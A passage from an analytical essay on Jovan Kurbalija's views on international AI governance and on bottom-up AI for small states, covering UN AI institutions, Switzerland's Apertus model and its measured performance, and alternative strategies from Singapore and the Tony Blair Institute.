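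Kurbalija exaggerates when he says that only the American and Chinese governments could have helped. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a channel must give its reasons and consider the owner's complaint. The owner can then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. A creator in Croatia has these rights, but not one in Serbia, which is outside the EU. The EU secured them by passing a law for a market too valuable for YouTube to leave. Serbia's market is too small for that, so it would need other countries to act with it, and Kurbalija thinks international talks fail to provide that kind of help.

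### Why he avoids AI summits

When the moderator of the forecast asked whether AI summits were just talk shops, Kurbalija said he avoids the big ones because speakers keep repeating the same words, "ethics, bias, ethics, bias". He enjoys meeting old friends at such events but seldom thinks they have helped governments protect anyone. He expected 2026 to bring "many events, discussions, but ultimately we won't be advancing". However, he still saw good discussions at the UN and welcomed its new convention on cybercrime.

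The main summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with a focus on AI safety. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) recounts that the hosts had shifted the focus towards inclusion and development by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries signed the New Delhi declaration. According to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, Kurbalija's colleague Marília Maciel argued that the event had exposed growing divisions, and that India had broadened the debate without securing many of its priorities.

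Diplo takes a more accommodating view of summits than its founder does. It published AI-generated reports on the New Delhi debates, and its page on the next summit, Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit*, says the meeting on 21–22 June 2027 will be "far more than just an event". Diplo can't easily ignore these summits because it trains and informs the people who attend them.

### What the UN achieved in 2026

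The UN provided the year's largest test of Kurbalija's low expectations. It had created two new institutions for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), an unsigned newsletter item from Diplo, suggested that the panel learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) how to bring science to diplomats.

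The AI panel presented its first report in July. Its members warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend any policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Ressa told UN News (2026) that the question now was whether member states would act.

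Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, although Tanner and colleagues write of all 193 UN members at one table. The US took part only at working level. The co-chairs recorded calls for more computing power, skills and cooperation for developing countries, but their summary doesn't commit anyone to providing them. The Dialogue also gave governments no new means of helping a citizen against a technology company.

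The Dialogue did expose one disagreement. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This matters to the old argument over whether processes should be multilateral, run by governments, or multistakeholder, with companies, experts and civil society also taking part. Kurbalija prefers multistakeholder processes, as does the Swiss government, whose minister Albert Rösti called for one, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). But including more groups doesn't settle whether capacity-building or safety should come first.

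Some observers were more hopeful. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July discussion in which several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence AI governance.

The Dialogue may have little time to show results, as it is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year mandate. The panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will be roughly three to six times as large when delegates reconvene. The UN is also changing its secretary-general. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues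 (2026) consider António Guterres's departure badly timed for AI governance because he had repeatedly pressed for guardrails.

Kurbalija's test is probably too strict for institutions this young. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 and agreed on a climate treaty four years later, so anyone who judged it after one report would have missed its main early success. He doesn't say how long a process should have before it must show results.

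### A warmer view in the *Global Times*

Kurbalija sounded more hopeful in an interview with the *Global Times*, which Digital Watch summarised. The interview probably dates from late 2025, since it marked ten years of China's slogan about a "community of shared future in cyberspace". He said that many UN initiatives widen the space for cooperation and help prevent deeper digital divisions. He also thought that China's Global Governance Initiative could open a new phase of international cooperation.

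Xi Jinping proposed that initiative at a meeting in Tianjin on 1 September 2025 (Chen and Zhang, 2025, *Global Governance Initiative responds to world’s expectation for stability, development and prosperity*). It is a set of principles for reforming world institutions, starting with the sovereign equality of states. The *Global Times* belongs to the party that Xi leads, so it was very unlikely to print an attack on his initiative. Diplo's summary is also nearly all paraphrase, so it is not a reliable way to judge how much Kurbalija hedged.

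The two assessments are partly compatible, because in the interview he described what cooperation could do, while in the forecast he described what it was likely to deliver within a year. He has long held that states have practical reasons to cooperate. At a seminar in Beijing in September 2024, he said that global digital governance is "not just a nice thing to do" but rests on real political interests, according to China Daily.

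The Chinese initiative fits Kurbalija's views less well when judged by his own test. A principle of sovereign equality gives the Serbian government no new power over YouTube. The initiative also centres on states, whereas he wants companies and civil society to take part. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing is using Washington's retreat from international rule-making to win the Global South over to a state-centred model of governing technology. The US is indeed retreating. On the morning of his forecast, Kurbalija heard that it would stop funding a number of organisations in Geneva. Trump had ordered a withdrawal from 31 UN bodies and 35 other organisations, according to Digital Watch.

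China has meanwhile been recruiting other countries. In July 2026, Chinese officials promoted open-source AI in Geneva under the banner of the "Group of Friends of Global Governance", a China-led alliance. Their audience included ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia, as Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported. In November, Premier Li Qiang spoke out against a "digital iron curtain", according to Tao and Yin (2026), in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*. Yet China is also building its own AI organisation in Shanghai. The new phase of cooperation that Kurbalija hoped for may happen within one of the hubs he predicted.

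### Three jobs for Geneva

Kurbalija doesn't think Geneva can do much about the rivalry, so he proposes work that its organisations could start anyway. The first proposal is apprenticeship on the Swiss model, in which diplomats and officials would learn about AI by building it. He says a first AI agent takes five minutes to make and a good one at least two months. Diplo already runs such a course, so it has an interest in the idea.

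His second proposal is that international organisations should verify information. Diplo has noticed that people used to visit its website for information, but many now get an answer from ChatGPT or Google and click through to check it. Organisations with recognised authority could set out to serve these visitors, but they would have to be careful about what they publish. In the same webinar, Kurbalija said that staff at an organisation he declined to name had left AI prompts in the text of a 120-page policy document on AI.

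The third is technical standards, where Geneva already has an important role. Engineers can sometimes agree where diplomats can't, but rivalry affects them too. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, told Tech Policy Press that it has become "much more difficult to reach consensus" (*Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*).

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes up a modest version of the idea, which Costa Rica suggested at the Dialogue. Countries would agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting AI incidents, so that they could understand one another's warnings while keeping their different laws.

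Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to rally middle powers behind such work, because it has strong AI safety research and talks to both Washington and Beijing. Britain also holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and could use it to seek agreement on incident reporting from a group that includes both the United States and China.

Incident reporting is the part most likely to pass Kurbalija's test. A small state can't inspect a frontier model itself, so a warning about a dangerous fault would help it protect its hospitals and networks. The benefit would depend on whether companies had to report faults promptly and whether governments outside the G20 received the reports.

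## What he advises smaller states to do

Kurbalija thinks small states will gain more from what they do at home than from international talks. In the January 2026 forecast, which Digital Watch transcribed, he said that as prime minister of "Ruritania", an imaginary small country that could be in Asia, Africa or Europe, he would spend money on schools, preserving local knowledge and open-source platforms rather than on a national rival to ChatGPT. He said delegates at UN events often regret that their country has no large language model, to which his answer is "who cares?", and that close to a thousand models already exist.

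He bases this partly on his claim that AI is becoming a commodity, but the advice doesn't depend on that claim, because Ruritania couldn't afford to build a frontier model even if such models turned out to matter a great deal.

### The AI Pareto paradox

During the forecast, the moderator asked how people would divide a sum of money between hardware, software, knowledge and data, staff, and organisation or governance. Kurbalija replied that about 80% of AI investment goes into hardware and brings only marginal improvements, while the neglected 20% could bring most of the impact. He calls this the AI Pareto paradox.

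He gave no data for these figures. They come from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that is not itself evidence about AI spending. The two kinds of spending are also hard to separate, because Ruritania can download a free model only if a company elsewhere has bought the chips to train it. If everyone stopped buying hardware, Ruritania would have few models to use with the curated knowledge.

The paradox is unsupported as a claim about the whole world. It is much more plausible for one small country, which can't afford to build frontier models but can use models that others paid for. This is free-riding, and it works as long as somebody keeps releasing good models.

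Kurbalija also thinks that a slow start in AI could be "a blessing" for developing countries. A country that starts late hasn't yet spent its budget on data centres, so it can put the money into teachers and local knowledge instead. He expects some data centres to become "digital graveyards" if technology no longer requires them.

But a delay helps only a government that has the means to use it well. Officials and students with an internet connection can already use foreign chatbots without waiting for their government, and by Kurbalija's own account they hand over their knowledge when they do. Many others have to start slowly. According to Digital Watch, he told the *Global Times* that a third of humanity is still offline and that inclusion also takes skills, market access and a part in decisions.

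### Building AI from the bottom up

Kurbalija was already proposing bottom-up AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *'Bottom-up AI and the Right to be Humanly Imperfect'*. He describes it as "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable".

Ruritania's foreign ministry, for example, would begin by downloading an open-weight model small enough to run on its own servers. Its staff would then gather the ministry's treaties, cables and briefing notes, remove outdated material, and label the rest. They might also build a knowledge graph, a map of how people, places and agreements are related. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* predicts that the next wave of innovation will come from this kind of work.

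The ministry can give the model this material in two ways. It can train the model further, which changes the weights, or it can leave the model unchanged and have a search program find relevant documents each time someone asks a question. The second method, retrieval-augmented generation, is usually cheaper and easier to keep current, because staff only need to replace a document when the facts change.

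Kurbalija wants the system to run on the ministry's machines so that its knowledge stays there. He expects small models to run on phones too.

The staff would learn by building the system themselves, as people do in Diplo's AI Apprenticeship. The method suits bottom-up AI because it takes someone who knows the ministry's work to tell a good answer from a merely fluent one. Diplo reports more than 100 participants in 18 months, which shows demand for the course but not whether the participants' employers ended up with AI they use.

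The last step is to make sure the ministry can leave its supplier, which is why Kurbalija wants interoperable standards. When the moderator asked whether the systems built by Diplo's apprentices were interoperable, he said they were within Diplo's own system, but that Diplo couldn't impose standards on OpenAI or Anthropic. Ruritania couldn't impose standards on those companies either.

A careful buyer can still get part of the benefit. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, designed its chatbot software so that it can replace the language model without changing the rest. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) also points to the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other tools, as a way to keep models replaceable.

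Kurbalija argues from his own writing that a small model is enough. When he analysed it over Christmas, he found that he used three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue. He asked why he would need a "super trooper AI platform" when a small AI could extend his own thinking. But these counts describe his prose, not the work he might give to a machine. Someone with the same vocabulary may need help checking a contract against hundreds of pages of foreign law, where the hard part is the reasoning.

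Kurbalija makes a better case in a post on humanitarian work, which Digital Watch's *Building trustworthy AI for humanitarian response* summarises. He argues that most humanitarian tasks, such as translation and guidance for volunteers, depend more on well-organised knowledge from experience than on massive infrastructure. This claim can be checked one task at a time, and Switzerland has begun to do so. He suggests starting with small pilots.

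### The Swiss AI Trinity

Kurbalija's fullest plan is for Switzerland, where Diplo is based. His "Swiss AI Trinity" would combine Zurich's entrepreneurship, Geneva's governance and the communes' tradition of local decision-making. Zurich has major technology firms and ETH Zurich, a leading technical university, while Geneva hosts international organisations.

The most distinctive part of the advice draws on Switzerland's communes. Under the Swiss principle of subsidiarity, decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, and cantons or communes run much of public life, including schools. Diplo applies this to AI, arguing that useful knowledge arises everywhere, on farms and in hotels as well as in universities, and that AI should be developed in those places too.

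Kurbalija proposes turning libraries, post offices and community centres into places where people learn about AI and use it, and offering small grants to help communities build their own tools, according to Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026*. Digital Watch's *Switzerland's unique AI path* reports that in an earlier post he also called for AI literacy from primary school onwards. Diplo's summaries give no budget for these proposals.

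He also cites a proposal for a "Geneva stack", a set of sovereign digital tools that public institutions would adopt together. Some of these tools already exist. In the Swiss SME Portal's *In IT, the state must lead by example*, Matthias Stürmer of the Bern University of Applied Sciences says Swiss companies such as Infomaniak and Proton offer email, document sharing and cloud services that compare well with those of the technology giants.

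Even so, leaving an established supplier is hard. According to Swissinfo, the Swiss government paid about 150 million francs for Microsoft licences at the end of 2024 without a public tender, because it had no real alternative.

Kurbalija expects the Swiss government to map where it stores critical data, protect sensitive areas such as health and elections, and run local systems where feasible. The government has begun something similar. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Digital Switzerland* page, a working group will review the administration's digital resources and identify the security and foreign policy risks they create. But that plan covers only the administration, not hospitals, companies or universities. The Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a conference on the subject in November 2026. In its programme, *AI Sovereignty* (2026),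 how to turn the existing plan into a national strategy was still listed as an open question.

### How good is Apertus?

Switzerland also has its own language model, Apertus, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. Unlike most models called open source, Apertus meets the strict definition, because its makers also published the training code and documented the data. About 40% of that data is in languages other than English, and *Apertus* (Hernández, 2026) reports that the model comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

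Diplo considers 70 billion parameters "sufficient for practical applications in academia, business, and government", and some users agree. The canton of Ticino runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* presents this as a way to keep control of both the data and the technology. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses a locally hosted Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Both uses are close to what Kurbalija means by bottom-up AI.

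The best evidence on quality comes from Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026). Liip runs a public chatbot, ZüriCityGPT, that answers questions about Zurich from the city's official website. The main version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's cloud, and a parallel version uses Apertus. Both search the same pages, so the comparison changes the model while keeping local knowledge nearly constant.

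In Liip's comparison on similar user questions, Apertus gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 81%. When Liip counted only good answers, the figures were 55% for Apertus and 72% for GPT-4o-mini. Apertus also scored lower on faithfulness (0.50 against 0.79), which measures how closely an answer follows its sources. Liip calls these practical product measures, not scientific benchmarks, and it had far fewer conversations with Apertus than with GPT-4o-mini.

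Kurbalija argues that results often depend less on new algorithms than on well-curated knowledge. Some of Liip's examples support him. When someone asked about the rules for Zurich's waste dump, Apertus found the relevant page and gave a detailed answer, while GPT-4o-mini said it couldn't provide specific rules. But both models had the same knowledge to draw on, and there was still a gap of 17 percentage points in good answers. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, cheap model from 2024, so a current frontier model would be a much harder test.

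Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap with commercial models but still trails them in faithfulness, and Liip hasn't yet used Apertus in a client project, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Artificialy, a Ticino company that often prefers Apertus for translation, finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. One of Artificialy's managers estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Part of the gap comes from openness, because a developer that must disclose and justify its training data can't use everything its rivals use.

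So Kurbalija is right about translation and simple public information, but a government that wants AI to write software or carry out long tasks would notice the difference.

C4DT describes two events from the first half of 2026 that strengthen Kurbalija's case for owning a modest system. The US restricted foreigners' access to some frontier models, and companies that rented AI used up their annual budgets in months. A ministry with its own model would have kept working at a predictable cost, and it could still rent a stronger model for non-sensitive tasks.

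### From Ticino to the Maldives

Ticino is a less useful example for Ruritania than its size suggests. It has about 350,000 people, fewer than many independent states, but it draws on resources that few small states have. Switzerland spends 3.3% of its GDP on research and development, according to EPFL's *Switzerland and AI*, and C4DT ranks the country first in the world for AI researchers and developers per head. Ticino also had a national AI model to download and a local company that knew how to adapt it.

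Mohamed Shareef, a former minister responsible for technology in the Maldives, describes small island states in a very different position. Their data protection authorities may have between one and five technical staff, and their computing often runs on expensive diesel power. A government buying a digital identity system may find two credible suppliers, neither of which needs the contract. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Shareef also describes a minister who must choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early warning at all. Local knowledge and a small language model wouldn't solve that minister's problem.

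In the humanitarian post, Kurbalija replies that open models and computing on phones and other small devices make working systems possible even where resources are scarce. Some communities have done this. *AI as commons* describes one that recorded 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, bought discounted chips and trained its own model with open tools. It also wrote a licence to stop others from using the recordings against the community. This supports his view that motivated people can do a lot with little money, but a speech project is narrower than running a ministry's AI for years.

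Shareef proposes that countries share the work through bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. Schoemaker and Kirk (2025), in *Digital sovereignty is now the big goal for small states*, also recommend that small states share infrastructure and negotiate jointly with suppliers. They point out that all of Bhutan's internet traffic passes through India and that South Africa surrounds Lesotho, so neither country can become independent by choosing the right software.

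Regional language-model projects already exist. EdTech Hub (2026) lists Latam-GPT, which is trained on Latin American theses, digitised books and congressional transcripts, and SEA-LION, a Singapore-led project for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION has adapted Apertus, among other models. Kurbalija's Ruritania acts alone, and his advice would be more useful to the poorest states if it began with how they could work with their neighbours.

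### Who keeps it running?

A small grant can start a local AI project, but somebody then has to update the documents, repair the software and replace the model when it becomes outdated. A ministry that rents AI leaves much of this work to the supplier, while one that runs its own has to do the work itself or pay someone else to do it.

The forecast doesn't say where that money would come from. The Swiss plan mentions a decentralised "cyber militia" for defence, which would depend on skilled volunteers, whom an island state lacks. Apertus needs new training runs to stay useful, and it already takes up a large share of Switzerland's public computing resources. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about this.

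The Tony Blair Institute has a more developed answer. It cites a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a small open-source program for keeping software logs, that put governments and banks around the world at risk. It wants other governments to create funds like Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which finds neglected software that many systems depend on, pays for its upkeep and commissions security audits. It also wants them to work with allies on shared software. For Ruritania, contributing to a joint fund would probably be cheaper than hiring its own specialists.

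Diplo has an interest in how governments answer these questions, because it teaches and builds the kind of AI that Kurbalija recommends. Besides the apprenticeship, it has a spin-off, fAIcon, that transcribes events and organises what people said. Swissinfo notes that Switzerland has long supported the foundation. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* openly presents Diplo's courses and tools as a contribution to the coming summit.

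The advice may still be right, and building such systems gives Kurbalija practical experience that many commentators lack. But before adopting the apprenticeship, a government should ask for evidence from organisations other than Diplo and compare the course with hiring a few engineers.

### Singapore's way and the Tony Blair Institute's

*The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that a small state should build bargaining power by becoming so useful to the AI industry that any country coercing it would also hurt itself. Singapore hosts more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables. It works with both the US and China rather than choosing between them, and has attracted Google and Amazon as well as Alibaba and Huawei. It also plans to triple its AI workforce to 15,000 and takes an active part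 in writing international rules.

Kurbalija's approach and Singapore's both put money into skills, and Kurbalija also wants Swiss start-ups to work with the foreign technology firms in Zurich. He considers data centres mostly a poor investment, while Singapore sees them as giving powerful companies and governments a reason to care what happens to the country. Few countries can copy Singapore's approach because it depends on the country's wealth and position on cable routes. Hosting both sides may also become harder as the rivalry deepens.

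The Tony Blair Institute's position is closer to Kurbalija's. It argues that training a national model from scratch is rarely a good use of public money, because the model falls behind within months and still depends on foreign chips. It advises countries to adapt open models instead, and to learn enough from doing so to build one if necessary. By this standard, Apertus is a doubtful investment as a product but a better one as training for Swiss researchers. The institute also wants governments to use their purchasing power to favour open standards, which would give companies some commercial incentive to provide the interoperability Kurbalija calls for.

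The institute wants governments to turn important datasets into shared resources, under open or controlled licences, so that companies and researchers can build on them, whereas Kurbalija wants to keep local knowledge local. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, 2026) reports that the Baltic states have tried both approaches. They develop their own specialised tools but also share national text collections with global corporations, because languages with little material online risk being left behind.

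If a country whose language has few speakers keeps all its data at home, the AI most people use could handle that language badly. Ruritania could publish its laws, schoolbooks and parliamentary debates for any developer to use, and keep its diplomatic cables and medical records on its own servers.
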